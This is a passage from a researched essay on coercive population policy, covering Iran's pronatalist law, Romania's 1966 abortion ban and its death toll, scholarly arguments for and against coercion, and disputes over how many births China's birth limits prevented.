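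Births might have fallen further without the law, so these numbers don't rule out an effect. The law probably led some women to have children they had not wanted. But any effect on births was too small to offset the effects of the economy and of a fall in marriages from 470,372 to 431,664 in a year. *Explaining recent fertility trends in Iran* finds that loans to newlyweds increased marriages, but that couples who took them had their first child later, the opposite of what the government intended.

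Mohammadbeigi blamed poor implementation, saying the government had fully enacted only about 15% of the law's provisions. Ben Sabti, an Israeli researcher on Iran, told The Jerusalem Post that people "know that there is no money for them". Femena had expected this in 2022, because loans and land need large budgets, while a ban on free contraceptives saves money immediately.

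## Did Romania try persuasion before it banned abortion?

Romania's leaders began with criminal law, while Iran's made speeches about large families for years before turning to it. In 1966 a government committee gave Romania's leaders a plan based largely on payments, childcare and education, but within two months they had replaced it with a ban on most abortions. When the ban lost most of its effect, the government increased surveillance.

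### From one ban to another

Communist Romania had banned abortion once before the 1966 decree. The penal code of 1948 followed a Soviet ban and set prison terms of up to a year for women who ended a pregnancy (Cozma 2012, *Viaţa unui decret*, a Romanian-language history of the decree). Illegal abortion remained common, and the authorities more or less knew about it. In September 1957, after the Soviet Union had changed its own law, Romania allowed abortion on request in the first three months. A woman needed nobody's approval, and the operation cost about two days' average pay.

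Contraceptives were scarce, so abortion became the main way to limit family size. Doctors performed 578,000 abortions in 1959 and 1,115,000 in 1965, when there were about four for every live birth. Horga, Gerdts and Potts, in *The remarkable story of Romanian women's struggle to manage their fertility*, put the average at 3.9 abortions over a woman's lifetime, the highest number ever recorded. Just before the ban, the total fertility rate was 1.9 children per woman.

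### The plan the leaders rejected

In February 1966 a committee under the health minister, Voinea Marinescu, began to study the falling birth rate. It blamed easy abortion, but also crowded flats, shift work and a lack of nursery places. The committee proposed birth bonuses, longer maternity leave and larger child allowances. It also wanted more contraceptives, sex education in schools, and films and plays to build public support for having children.

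Even this plan was not purely voluntary. It would have taxed childless people and required women to get a commission's approval for an abortion, on medical or social grounds. But women who were over 40 or had two living children could still have had one.

*Ceausescu's population policy* (Soare, 2013) uses the party's archives to describe how Nicolae Ceaușescu, party leader since 1965, discussed the plan with his senior colleagues on 2 August. Alexandru Drăghici, a former interior minister, objected to the bonuses, saying it was "as if the state should buy these children". The prime minister, Ion Gheorghe Maurer, thought the 1957 law had been a mistake, but warned that "we cannot force the family to have more children" than it wants. Ceaușescu replied that births were not a private matter, because "each man has obligations toward society". He gave officials two weeks to draft a ban and told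 them to leave out contraception.

| | Committee's plan | Policy adopted in September 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Allowed on medical or social grounds, over age 40, or after two children | Illegal, with six exceptions |
| Contraception | Greater supply, with education | Left out |
| Spending on families | 1,076 million lei | 98.1 million lei |
| Revenue from new taxes and fees | 950 million lei | 210 million lei |
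| Effect on the state budget | Loss of 126 million lei | Gain of 111.9 million lei |

Soare concludes that Ceaușescu wanted the most births for the least money. Other historians stress his nationalism or the leaders' traditional view of the family. The minutes contain plenty of moral outrage about abortion and divorce, which helps explain the ban. But cost better explains why the leaders also dropped most of the bonuses, which the state could have paid alongside a ban.

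On 20 September Ceaușescu consulted more than 30 medical specialists. None opposed a severe restriction, though several questioned details such as the age limit. He told them he had grown up as one of ten children in a single room. When someone pointed out that nobody had prepared the public, he answered that people had known about the decree for three months and that workers and peasants were looking forward to it.

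At the final meeting a week later, a deputy prime minister, Alexandru Bîrlădeanu, asked whether fear of the prosecutor might lead doctors to endanger women in an emergency. A health ministry official replied that if the woman died, the doctor would be accused of manslaughter. The leaders adopted the decree unchanged.

### What Decree 770 required

The decree of 1 October 1966 allowed an abortion only if:

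- the pregnancy endangered the woman's life and nothing else could remove the danger
- a parent had a serious disease that was hereditary or caused severe birth defects
- the woman had a severe physical, mental or sensory disability
- she was over 45
- she had given birth to four children and was caring for them
- the pregnancy resulted from rape or incest.

A medical commission had to approve each abortion. In an emergency, a doctor could operate without its approval but had to notify a prosecutor in writing within 24 hours. A companion decree made divorce so difficult that the number of divorces fell from 25,804 in 1966 to 48 in 1967.

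Suppose Ana and Joseph had lived in Bucharest in 1967 with two children, and Ana was pregnant again. The committee's plan would have let her choose an abortion, but the decree required her to have this child and normally made later abortions illegal until she had four children or was over 45. Joseph could probably still have bought condoms. Soare finds that the government at first left modern contraceptives such as the pill neither legal nor illegal and prohibited them only in the 1980s, although Human Rights Watch's *It's Happening Even Without You Noticing* (2025) describes the decree as a ban on contraception too.

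Propaganda came with the ban. The party newspaper *Scînteia* published the decree with an editorial that called population growth an honour and an obligation for every family. In 1969 officials announced that a computer had picked the twenty-millionth Romanian from 1,000 babies born on the same day. According to Cozma, the choice was not random, because the child had to be a boy from an untroubled family that did not belong to an ethnic minority.

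There was some encouragement to have children before the ban. Cozma writes that the press had prepared the public for the decree, and mentions an article by the head of the writers' union about peasant families competing to have the most children. A 1950 law, later repealed by *Decretul 197/1977* (1977), had also offered aid to families with four or more children. But a few articles could not show whether persuasion would raise births, and the aid did nothing for a couple deciding whether to have a second or third child. The leaders had better evidence about bans. The committee's study partly defended the 1957 law as an attempt to reduce the clandestine abortions of the previous decade.

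### As the ban wore off

Within months of the ban, registered abortions fell to a twentieth of their earlier number, and births roughly doubled between 1966 and 1967. Köksal, Balbo and Billari (2026), in *Abortion Ban and the Next Generation’s Family Formation Decisions*, compare Romania with five other countries in the Soviet bloc. From 1967 to 1971, the total fertility rate averaged about 3.21 in Romania and about 2.15 in the other five, so a regional trend cannot explain the jump. Köksal and colleagues say the ban came without warning. Even if people had heard about it beforehand, as Ceaușescu claimed, the warning would have been little use to couples who could not get reliable contraceptives.

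The fertility figures below come from Horga and colleagues.

| Period | Children per woman | Law on abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the ban | 1.9 | Legal on request |
| 1967–68 | 3.6 | Decree 770 in force |
| 1970 | 2.9 | Decree 770 in force |
| 1980–84 | 2.2 | Decree 770 in force |
| 1985–89 | 2.3 | Decree 770 with tighter exceptions |
| 1990 | 1.8 | Legal on request |
| 1993–94 | 1.4 | Legal on request |

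Couples gradually found illegal contraceptives and, through friends, people who would perform abortions. By the early 1980s, more than four-fifths of the initial rise in fertility had disappeared.

This decline became more awkward in 1974, when the party called for a population of at least 25 million by 1990 and 30 million by 2000. It later lowered the first figure slightly and stopped mentioning the second. The government introduced aid for mothers with many children in 1972, but it mostly tried to stop people from getting around the ban.

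Human Rights Watch describes compulsory medical check-ups with police present and informants, usually medical workers or students, who spied on women. The security police investigated suspected abortions. In 1985 the government raised the threshold for a legal abortion from four children to five. Couples still childless after two years of marriage paid extra tax unless they had a medical reason. The 1966 package had already included a tax on the childless.

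Our World in Data's *The human cost of unsafe abortions* (2026) notes that the government at one point relaxed the policy by lowering the minimum age for a legal abortion from 45 to 40, but later raised it again.

The examinations are the best-known part of the policy and among the hardest to measure. They were meant to detect pregnancies early, and a woman would have found it harder to end a pregnancy unnoticed once a doctor had recorded it. According to Our World in Data, working women were examined every month and could lose medical care, pensions and social support if they missed an examination. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2019) also calls the examinations monthly. E-International Relations' *Bodies of Resistance*, a student paper that draws on Romanian historians, describes quarterly checks from 1984 in factories and even high schools. The Los Angeles Times' *Romania Abortions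 Soar Since the Revolution* (1990), a report from the time, says only that they were periodic.

None of these accounts gives the share of women whom doctors examined. Practice may well have differed between workplaces, and factory checks would have missed women who did not work in factories. Doctors did carry out compulsory examinations, but this evidence does not show that the state examined every woman every month.

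Fertility was only about 0.1 higher in 1985–89 than in the five years before. The stricter rules may have prevented a further fall, since fertility dropped to 1.8 within a year of repeal. Even so, the gain was tiny compared with the one in 1967, and the government intruded far more into people's lives to get it.

### Complying on paper

In *The Politics of Duplicity*, Kligman (1998) examines the hypocrisy the policy produced. People learned to appear obedient in public while evading the rules in private, and doctors and officials took part.

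Doctors could protect some women who arrived at a hospital bleeding, because an illegal abortion can look like a natural miscarriage, which was not a crime. Cozma explains that doctors who saw no convincing sign of an induced abortion, such as a perforated uterus or sepsis, usually recorded a miscarriage. Some of those records must have been true, but others concealed an abortion, protecting the patient and keeping the doctor out of a criminal case. A laboratory examination could still expose the abortion and lead to an investigation.

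Officials also met goals on paper. In 1966 Romania needed 69,000 nursery places and had 11,800. By 1970 it had added 6,500, but Soare found that many of these came from crowding more children into existing nurseries. Fear of punishment gave Indian staff reason to report operations that never took place and Romanian doctors reason to hide real ones, so both governments knew less about what people were doing.

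The rules could also work against their apparent purpose. Some women qualified for a legal abortion because pregnancy was dangerous for them, yet doctors could not prescribe them the pill. When a gynaecologist complained about this in the 1980s, the health minister replied that suppressing a woman's ability to have children was against the law.

### The deaths

Horga and colleagues report that maternal mortality rose from 85 deaths per 100,000 live births in 1965 to 169 in 1989. Unsafe abortion accounted for 147 of the 169. Deaths from other complications of pregnancy and birth kept falling, so worsening maternity care does not explain the increase. *Reductions in abortion-related mortality following policy reform* gives the 1989 figure as 170, and E-International Relations cites an older study's figure of 159. By any of these figures, the rate had roughly doubled by 1989, when it was the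 highest in Europe.

Many of the people who performed illegal abortions had no medical training. They used unsterilised metal instruments or toxic substances, and women bled heavily or developed infections. Many of these women feared prosecution and stayed away from hospital until it was too late. Human Rights Watch adds that authorities refused permission for an abortion at the slightest suspicion of an illegal attempt, which left some women to die even after a miscarriage.

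The new government repealed the decree on 26 December 1989, the day after Ceaușescu's execution. Within a year, maternal mortality halved to 84 deaths per 100,000 live births. Hospitals could hardly have improved that much in a year of revolution, so the fall is very strong evidence that the ban had caused most of the deaths from abortion.

A common estimate is that about 10,000 women died from unsafe abortions under the decree. Hannah Ritchie, writing for Our World in Data, could not find a solid original source for it, so she made her own calculation. Judging from a chart, she assumed an average of 100 abortion deaths per 100,000 live births and applied it to all births from 1966 to 1989, which gave about 9,500 deaths. She puts the plausible range for the rate at 80 to 120, which gives 7,600 to 11,400 deaths. The true number could be higher if doctors or families hid the cause of death,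 and some experts think it was much higher. But some of these women might have died even without the ban, because many abortions took place outside hospitals when the operation was legal.

Köksal and colleagues cite unofficial estimates that parents abandoned or institutionalised 150,000 to 200,000 children during the ban. Poor families were the most likely to give up a child, because they could least afford to raise another or to get around the law. The orphanages were dirty and badly understaffed, and many of the children developed disabilities or infectious diseases.

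In 1990 Romania recorded 913,973 abortions and 314,746 births. Contraceptives then spread slowly, through donations, pharmacies and new family planning clinics. By 2010 the abortion rate had fallen from 163.6 to 10.1 per 1,000 women, and abortion-related deaths from 147 to 5.2 per 100,000 live births. After its initial fall, fertility stayed at about 1.3 children per woman, even as more couples used contraception. The 1966 committee's proposal to supply contraceptives and teach people about them therefore could probably have prevented a great many abortions, but it would not have given Ceaușescu the births he wanted.

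## What pushes a campaign from persuasion toward coercion, and is the drift inevitable?

The idea that persuasion drifts into coercion fits some of the five countries much better than others. It fits India, where two decades of advice and payments came before the mass forced sterilisations. It also fits Iran's campaign for more births, which went from speeches to criminal law in about nine years. China's leaders tried advice twice but dropped it each time for unrelated political reasons. Singapore went as far as penalties and then reversed its aim. Iran's campaign for smaller families hardly escalated at all, and Romania's government started with a ban. Any explanation of the drift also has to account for the campaigns that didn't follow this pattern.

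### A shortfall of 150 couples

A target can produce coercion that nobody in the government wants. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 couples, the ministry wants 600 to be using contraception by the end of the year. Posters and home visits persuade 300 couples. The ministry then offers a payment, which brings in another 150 but leaves the district 150 short of the target.

The next 150 couples have to come from the 550 who have turned down both the advice and the money. The payment won over 150 of the 700 couples who were still refusing, or 21%. The couples who were easiest to convince have already agreed, so the next measure has to win over 27% of a more reluctant group, and another round of posters won't do that.

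A minister can close the gap by using stronger methods, lowering the target or extending the deadline. Lowering the target to 450 might do little more than embarrass the ministry. The district officer can't change the target or the deadline, because superiors set both. If the officer's salary depends on reaching 600, the main thing left to adjust is the pressure on the couples. Better clinics might persuade some of the 550, but training staff could easily take longer than the months left.

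The officer could also cheat by inventing couples or by recruiting people who were unlikely to have more children anyway. Indian staff recruited many such people and probably inflated their totals. Cheating protects the officer but does little to change the birth rate, so the ministry may decide it needs a higher target.

Senior officials could correct the target, but they also have superiors to please. *Theorizing the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power* describes how both the family planning ministry and the states raised their targets during India's Emergency to satisfy Sanjay Gandhi.

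The size of the target matters as much as whether there is one. If the ministry had asked for 400 couples, the officer would have passed the target with payments alone and had no reason to threaten anybody.

### The case for going beyond persuasion

In the late 1960s several American scholars argued that voluntary programmes would fall short almost everywhere, however well officials ran them. The sociologist Kingsley Davis, in *Population Policy* (1967), pointed out that family planning helps couples have the number of children they want, which may not be the number their country can support. He wrote that couples do not plan the size of a nation's population any more than they plan the growth of its income.

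He worked this out for Taiwan, the main showpiece of the voluntary approach. Women there had been having about 6.5 children each. If they all had perfect contraceptives and stopped at the number they wanted, they would still have about 4.5, and the population would grow by close to 3% a year, doubling in less than 25 years.

Davis also criticised family planners for treating refusal as ignorance. They assumed that a woman who wanted "as many as God sends" needed education, when her society rewarded her for having children. He took her reasons seriously but was no more cautious as a result, and concluded that governments should change the rewards. His suggestions included smaller tax breaks for parents, shorter paid maternity leave and an end to housing priority for large families, all of which Singapore had adopted by 1973. He wrote that direct compulsion was unnecessary, yet he also listed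 compulsory abortion for unmarried women.

His argument was weakest on how fast people's wishes could change. He expected Taiwanese couples to want fewer children as the island modernised, but his guide to how many they would want was the American ideal of the time, 3.4 children. *Population Policy* (Todd, 1972), a reply to the advocates of compulsion, put the American fertility rate below 2.5 by 1970. Taiwan's rate is now among the lowest in the world.

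RAND's *International Family Planning Programs* gives a different answer to the critics of the 1960s: surveys since then have consistently found many couples who want no more children but are not using contraception. This is a good reply to anyone who thought villagers had no interest in birth control, but it does not refute Davis, who accepted that programmes could prevent unwanted births and doubted only that this would be enough.

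The biologist Garrett Hardin went further in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined herders who share a pasture. Each herder keeps the whole profit from an extra animal but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing, so they all add animals until they ruin the pasture. Hardin thought parents were in the same position when society shares the cost of their children. He expected appeals to conscience to fail because the people who ignored them would have the most children. He denied any right to unlimited births and recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of people affected".

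Golding and Golding (1971) argue in *Ethical and Value Issues in Population Limitation and Distribution* that if most people were willing to vote for drastic limits, most would probably already want small families, and the limits would hardly be necessary. The coercion would then apply mainly to the minority who disagreed, and the state would need a large repressive apparatus to control them. Hardin seems to have had taxes in mind, which need much less enforcement, so the objection is strongest against birth limits and compulsory sterilisation.

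Todd objected that people in France and elsewhere in western Europe had limited their families voluntarily because children were expensive, housing was short or another pregnancy threatened the mother's health, whereas Hardin wrote as if only conscience held parents back. Unlike Hardin's herders, parents bear much of the cost of a child themselves. Todd also complained that eminent scientists offered political prescriptions in the same tone of authority as their findings. Song Jian did much the same in China a few years later.

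In 1969 Bernard Berelson, president of the Population Council, assessed the stronger proposals in "Beyond Family Planning". He sorted 29 of them into eight groups and rated each on six criteria, which Golding and Golding list: whether the technology was available or likely to be, whether governments would approve, whether officials could administer the measure, whether the society could afford it, whether it was morally acceptable, and whether it would work. Most of the proposals that looked effective did badly on at least one other criterion, and they generally compared poorly with ordinary family planning, whose effectiveness he presumed to be "moderately high".

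Berelson's method was better than asking only what would lower births fastest. But by "morally acceptable" he mainly meant that the people affected would accept the measure, which is a weaker test than whether it respected their rights. He also asked what a government could manage in the next decade or two. Limits on what it could manage kept India, his main example, from adopting a national sterilisation law in 1976, but such limits disappear once a government has hired enough staff.

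### Does one step make the next more likely?

Golding and Golding warned that cutting benefits for large families would hurt poor children most. If American society went that far, they wrote, "it will not be long before it goes completely Spartan". This is a slippery-slope argument, which opposes a mild measure because it may lead to a harsh one. Such arguments have a poor reputation because people often don't explain why the first measure would lead to the second.

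The legal scholar Eugene Volokh tried to explain what causes such slides in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). One measure can make the next easier to carry out. A register of gun owners, for example, makes it easier to confiscate guns later, even if nobody planned to. China's records of women's periods and Iran's register of pregnancies made enforcement easier in the same way. Attitudes can also change, because some people take the existence of a law as evidence that it is right. And people who would never have voted for a harsh rule may agree to tighten a mild one that others are ignoring, like the officer facing the district's shortfall.

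Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman applied this reasoning in 2009 to soft paternalism, which steers people towards choices supposedly better for them while leaving the alternatives open. They argued that policies form a gradient from default settings to bans, with no obvious place to stop. The ideas that justify the first step are also vague. If a government may correct people's choices because it knows what they really want, it has a similar reason to correct those choices more firmly when people opt out.

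Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made the case for such steering in *Nudge* (2008), had three replies to the worry that it leads to coercion. First, people should judge each proposal on its merits and oppose a later step if it is a bad one. Second, an easy way to opt out makes a slide into coercion less likely. Third, some influence is unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put some food first.

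The advice to judge each step separately works for a legislature that can debate each one, but it is much less help to a district officer who has a quota, a deadline and no authority to reconsider the programme. The right to opt out protects people only if somebody enforces it. In 1976 no national law required Indian men to be sterilised, but men still lost their rations for refusing. Some influence is unavoidable, because a clinic must describe contraceptives in some order, but it does not have to set a quota for them.

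Singapore is good evidence against the strong form of the argument, that a mild step guarantees a harsh one. Its government took benefits away from large families, as Golding and Golding feared, but never went on to use mass force. A mild step may still make a harsh one more likely, depending on the conditions in which officials take it.

### Six suspected causes in five countries

The table covers the period when each government was adopting or using its strongest measures. For Iran, this means the campaign for more births.

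| Suspected cause | China, 1971–83 | India, 1976–77 | Singapore, 1973–84 | Iran, 2012–21 | Romania, 1966–89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical target with a deadline | Yes | Yes | Until the mid-1970s | A hoped-for total, no date | Only from 1974 |
| Officials judged on counts | Yes | Yes | No sign of it | No sign of it | Unclear |
| Refusal read as ignorance | Not prominent | Yes | Not prominent | Unclear | No; leaders saw a neglected duty |
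| Declared state of emergency | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Confident projections | From 1978 | In part | For the graduate scheme | Yes, on ageing | Little part in the ban |
| No court, press or election able to stop it | Yes | Yes | In part | Largely | Yes |

Five countries are too few to separate six causes statistically, and someone else might fill in a few cells differently. The order of events within each country is better evidence of cause than the number of "yes" cells.

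China and India, the two countries that used mass physical force, both set deadlines and judged officials on counts, as the arithmetic of the shortfall would predict. Singapore had national targets but apparently no personal quotas for nurses, and it went no further than penalties. Romania shows the limits of this explanation, because its government banned abortion eight years before it announced a population target. Officials don't have to recruit anyone for a ban, so targets seem to explain forced operations better than they explain bans.

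Quotas were not enough by themselves either, since Indian health workers had lived with them for ten years before the surge of 1976.

India provides clear examples of family planners treating refusal as ignorance. *Reproductive Politics and the Making of Modern India* describes women in the village of Gomet who told a family planner that they wanted a school for their girls, to give them a better life. Educated women tend to have fewer children, so a school might also have served the government's goal, but the programme was there to offer contraception. The same book reports that family planners noticed women coming to meetings to ask about infertility, and used this interest mainly to draw them into birth control. Ignoring what women asked for probably made stronger measures look necessary.

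Elsewhere there is little evidence for this cause, and officials can override a refusal even when they understand it. Ceaușescu's colleagues knew that Romanian couples wanted small families, but thought that couples owed the state more children. Davis took women's reasons seriously and still argued for pressure.

Only India declared a state of emergency, but talk of crisis was much more common. In the 1960s India's health minister, Sushila Nayar, told scientists that in a programme run on a war footing "an occasional casualty should not scare you away", although she added that they should avoid casualties if they could. Language like this makes harm easier to excuse, but it can't explain much of the difference between countries, because people talked of a population crisis in so many of them, including ones that never used force.

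Chinese officials had been enforcing birth limits for years before Song Jian produced his population projections, so the projections could help justify a harsher limit but could not have started the campaign. The same is probably true of the forecasts about ageing in Iran.

The explanation that best fits the cases is that no one was able to object. All four governments that used force or criminal law faced weak or silenced opposition, and Hardee and colleagues associate mandatory contraception with authoritarian rule. India comes closest to a test, because the same quota system operated with and without working democratic checks and led to mass force only without them. The test is not clean, because Sanjay Gandhi and the new population policy arrived at the same time as those checks stopped working.

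Peru is a partial exception. It had an elected president in the 1990s, when health workers with sterilisation quotas coerced women, most of them rural and indigenous. Elections do little to protect people who are few in number or live far from the capital. Governments that face no opposition also don't always resort to coercion. Iran after 1989 had almost no independent courts or free press, yet its campaign for smaller families stayed mostly voluntary.

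### Are these five famous because they went wrong?

This analysis rests on five countries that people still write about. Three of them, China, India and Romania, are well known largely because their governments did terrible things, so the sample probably makes coercion look more common than it was. To find out whether targets or payments lead to coercion, we also need to study campaigns that used them and did not become notorious.

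*The Global Family Planning Revolution* (Robinson and Ross, 2007) collects 23 case studies of early national programmes, including those in Egypt, Colombia, Nepal, Kenya, Singapore and the Shah's Iran. Hardee and colleagues describe large-scale mandatory contraception in China, India and Peru. Only India is in the collection, which suggests that mass force was rare among early programmes. Robinson and Ross conclude that the "experiment" mostly worked, in that the programmes contributed substantially to the spread of contraception and the fall in fertility.

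This collection is also biased, because several contributors helped to run or advise the programmes they describe. The chapter on South Korea, for instance, has a co-author who helped to design the country's programme, and the editors hoped that the book would confirm the programmes' legacy. The book has no chapter on China, which had the largest programme. The 23 cases are still a useful corrective, but we can't learn from them what share of programmes used milder coercion that nobody investigated.

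**Indonesia** had most of the suspected causes of coercion. In the 1970s its national family planning board gave workers targets for recruiting new users. On Java, the results were an important part of how officials, from village heads to governors, were evaluated. If a couple turned down a visiting motivator, the village head or another administrator might visit next. People also disapproved of local leaders whose wives did not use contraception. Some critics called the system authoritarian and coercive. Chauls, a researcher whose findings Hardee and colleagues summarise, examined the allegations in detail and concluded that coercion had probably occurred but was very rare. He noted that the board understood that coercion would damage the programme.

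Chauls may well be right, but coercion is hard to count in a dictatorship. President Suharto's government restricted the press, so couples had few ways to report threats, and a visit from the village head could intimidate them without an explicit threat. Indonesia shows that targets need not end in mass force, but it is weaker evidence that couples were free to refuse.

The targets also had a legitimate use. Indonesia moved away from them in the late 1990s, and another researcher, Hayes, argues that the programme's management then suffered because the board found no other way to stay focused.

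The best-known dispute about payments concerns Bangladesh. From 1965, when the country was still East Pakistan, people who had a sterilisation received a small sum and clean clothing, which for a woman meant a sari to wear home. In 1985 American opponents of family planning aid alleged that the payments were coercive. Political appointees in the Reagan administration claimed that women could use the money to "add a new wing to their house". Academics and activists who thought foreigners were imposing family planning on poor countries made similar accusations. The payment did not cover everyone's costs, and extensive reviews found that it had little influence on people's decisions.

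The payments to staff caused more trouble. Motivators earned a fee for each patient, so they promoted sterilisation over other methods, exaggerated its benefits and played down its disadvantages. Some used coercive tactics. USAID, the American aid agency, withdrew its funding for all incentives, but Bangladesh's government kept them, judging that better access outweighed fairly infrequent abuse. Much of USAID's monitoring ended along with its funding, so the programme lost one of its checks on these abuses.

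During the famine in Bihar, India, starving people accepted sterilisation for the money, while in Bangladesh a sari and a small sum seem to have persuaded few people. Recruiters in both countries had a financial reason to mislead people, so paying them for each operation looks more dangerous than covering a patient's bus fare.

South Korea's programme resembled India's on paper. By the mid-1960s it had 2,200 full-time field workers, a network of IUD quotas and a goal of cutting population growth to 1.2% a year by 1980. Davis, who doubted that the programme had much effect on births, reported that 89% of Koreans favoured contraception in 1965 and that the programme appealed mainly to women in their thirties with at least four children, including two sons. This may explain why officials had less need for force, since they were mostly recruiting women who had already had the children they wanted.

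**Thailand** started its national programme in the late 1960s and promoted contraceptives with humour and stunts. Dérer, in *Thailand's success story*, calls the programme voluntary and groups South Korea's and Indonesia's with it. She reports that Thai fertility fell from above six children per woman to below two in about two decades. Dérer writes for a project that favours smaller populations, so she has a reason to present such campaigns kindly. But Hardee and colleagues searched for cases of coercion and describe none from Thailand or South Korea.

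All four countries spent much of this period under military or military-backed governments. The lack of free elections therefore can't be enough to turn a campaign coercive, even when officials also have targets.

Governments have also backed away from birth limits. Vietnam introduced a one-or-two-child policy in 1988, then recognised in 2003 that couples could choose freely. Births rose, and the ruling party again declared strong support for a two-child limit, but Hardee and colleagues found few signs that anyone was forced to obey it. Rwanda's government said in 2007 that it was considering a three-child limit, and Nigeria's president raised the same idea in 2012. Both proposals met widespread opposition, and neither country adopted a limit. Rwanda's district mayors have yearly targets for contraceptive use in their performance contracts. Some observers worry about community pressure there,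 though Hardee and colleagues knew of no reported coercion.

### Which causes hold up

Drift toward coercion is not inevitable. Thailand, South Korea and Iran after 1989 all reached small family sizes without mass force, and Singapore's government stopped partway toward coercion. The evidence is strong because a few clear exceptions are enough to refute a universal rule, and mass force would have been hard to hide for decades.

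The best-supported explanation is that coercion becomes much more likely when officials must meet a fixed quota for operations or permitted births, lose pay or rank if they fail, and deal with people who can't safely refuse or complain. China, India and Peru all fit this pattern, and the shortfall arithmetic explains how the pressure on officials reaches couples. Indonesia and South Korea had some version of the same combination without known mass force, so it raises the risk of coercion but doesn't make it inevitable.

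The two groups may differ in the gap between the state's goal and what people wanted. Chinese villagers needed sons, but the state wanted them to stop at one child. Many Korean women wanted to stop after four, and the state helped them. This explanation also fits Romania and today's Iran, where couples want fewer children than their governments do. The evidence for this cause is only moderate, because the comparison was made after the outcomes were known and few surveys measured people's wishes reliably. Officials can also misjudge the gap, as they did in Uttar Pradesh. Part of the shortfall there came from poor service, and better clinics could have reduced it without any pressure.

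## Did coercion achieve the demographic goals, and what did it cost?

Measuring a policy's effect on births requires an estimate of how many there would have been without it, which nobody can observe. The effect is easier to judge in Romania, where births roughly doubled within a year of the ban while neighbouring countries had no such jump. It is much harder to judge in China, because the campaign lasted more than forty years, and in that time people also moved to cities, stayed longer at school and grew richer. Those changes tend to lower births even without official pressure. Estimates of how many births the limits prevented after 1979 range from no measurable number to 400 million.

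### The 400 million births

The Chinese government's claim to have prevented 400 million births began with a study sponsored by its birth planning commission in the late 1990s. Officially, the crude birth rate (births per 1,000 people per year) had fallen from 37.0 in 1950 to 33.4 in 1970. The researchers extended that trend in a straight line to 28.4 in 1998 and treated the line as the birth rate China would have had without the policy. Actual births from 1970 to 1998 were 338 million fewer than the line implied.

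The line is a poor summary even of the years it is based on. The birth rate was 34.0 per 1,000 people in 1957, 18.2 in 1961 (during the famine) and 43.4 in 1963. Extending the line also meant assuming that the rate would keep falling by less than 0.2 a year, however fast the country developed.

*Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2018) traces the claim that birth planning prevented 400 million births in China. By 2006 the commission had reason to fear for its future, because the census had shown fertility well below replacement and leading demographers wanted to phase out the one-child limit. Its minister announced that birth planning had prevented 400 million births since 1970, and said the figure excluded any effect of economic development. In 2009 a vice minister repeated the figure at the Copenhagen climate conference but gave the starting date as 1980.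 This change credited the one-child policy with births prevented in the 1970s, when most of the fall in fertility took place.

In *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, Whyte, Wang and Cai compared the official projection with birth rates in other countries. They found 16 countries with at least a million people and a birth rate between 30 and 38 per 1,000 people in 1970, including Brazil, Thailand, South Korea and Venezuela. None had mandatory birth control. Their average birth rate was 35.6 in 1970, slightly above China's, and fell to 22.0 by 1998. The official projection for China in 1998 was 29% higher than that average. In a country of about 1.24 billion people, the difference amounts to some 8 million births in 1998 alone. The official study credited China's policy with preventing those births, although the other countries had reached the lower rate without such a policy.

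Whyte, Wang and Cai think coercion played "the dominant role" in the fertility decline of the 1970s, and that economic development explains most of the smaller decline after 1980. They did not use their comparison to calculate their own total.

### A defence of the large number

Goodkind projected China's population from 1970 as if its fertility had followed the average path of the 16 countries the critics used. On this path, China would have had 520 million more people in 2015 than it did. Using Vietnam instead, which had a similar culture and government and a milder two-child policy, he got 360 million more. India's path gave 940 million more, which he considers too high because Indians had less schooling.

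These totals count people and include descendants. A girl whose birth the campaign prevented in 1975 would have been 25 in 2000 and might have had children of her own. Goodkind calls such women "averted mothers" and calculates that by 2012 they accounted for most of the yearly shortfall in births. This effect is real, but it makes the total keep growing long after the policy ended, to almost a billion by 2060. In *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar*, Hvistendahl (2017) reported that Goodkind's colleagues found the work flawed and irresponsible. Wang and colleagues pointed out that even with the 16 countries, Goodkind's tables give only 381 million for 2005, the year by which the minister had claimed 400 million.

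Goodkind's boldest claim is that the one-child era accounts for 400 million of the 520 million. He estimated that the campaign of the 1970s had left China with 73 million fewer children by 1980. He projected that, at China's later birth rates, those missing children and their descendants would have numbered 122 million by 2015, and he attributed the rest of the 520 million to the one-child limits. That remainder also includes the effect of anything else that lowered Chinese births after 1980, such as unusually fast economic growth.

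He answers that the growth came too late. China's fertility had fallen to 1.5 by 2000, when income per person was only about $2,900. Taiwan reached 1.5 a year later with roughly nine times that income. When other Asian countries first passed $3,000, Vietnam's fertility was 1.9 and the rest were at 2.1 or above. This is a good argument that the limits still mattered in the 1990s, though it doesn't show how much.

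### A synthetic China

Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China*, tried to make the choice of comparison less subjective. They used synthetic control, in which a computer searches for the weighted mix of countries that best matches China before a policy began. The matching variables included fertility, income, schooling and life expectancy. They then used the mix's later fertility to estimate what China's would have been without the policy.

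The mix of countries that best matched China before 1973 was 37% India, 21% Jordan, 15% Thailand and 10% Ireland, with small shares of many others. Compared with this mix, the "later, longer, fewer" campaign had reduced China's population by about 85 million by the end of the 1970s, with a plausible range of 60 to 94 million. A second mix, used to assess the one-child policy, was matched to the years 1973 to 1979 and was three-quarters South Korea. China's fertility after 1979 did not differ significantly from the second mix's.

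Goodkind (2019), in *Formal comment on “Assessing the impact of the ‘one-child policy’ in China”*, objected that South Korea was developing faster than almost any other country and was about two decades ahead of China. A mix made mostly of South Korea will predict a steep fall in births with or without birth limits. Missing data had also removed 123 countries from the pool, and their fertility averaged one birth higher than that of the 64 that remained. He found it hard to believe that sterilising nearly one in four Chinese women in the early 1980s had no effect.

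He thinks the limits prevented a rebound in fertility. Couples wanted to make up for births they had postponed, the government had just allowed earlier marriage, and the break-up of collective farms had weakened monitoring in the villages. He assumes that fertility would otherwise have risen from 2.8 to 4. Some rebound is likely, but 4 is little more than a guess, and he concedes that it can't be tested against any other country.

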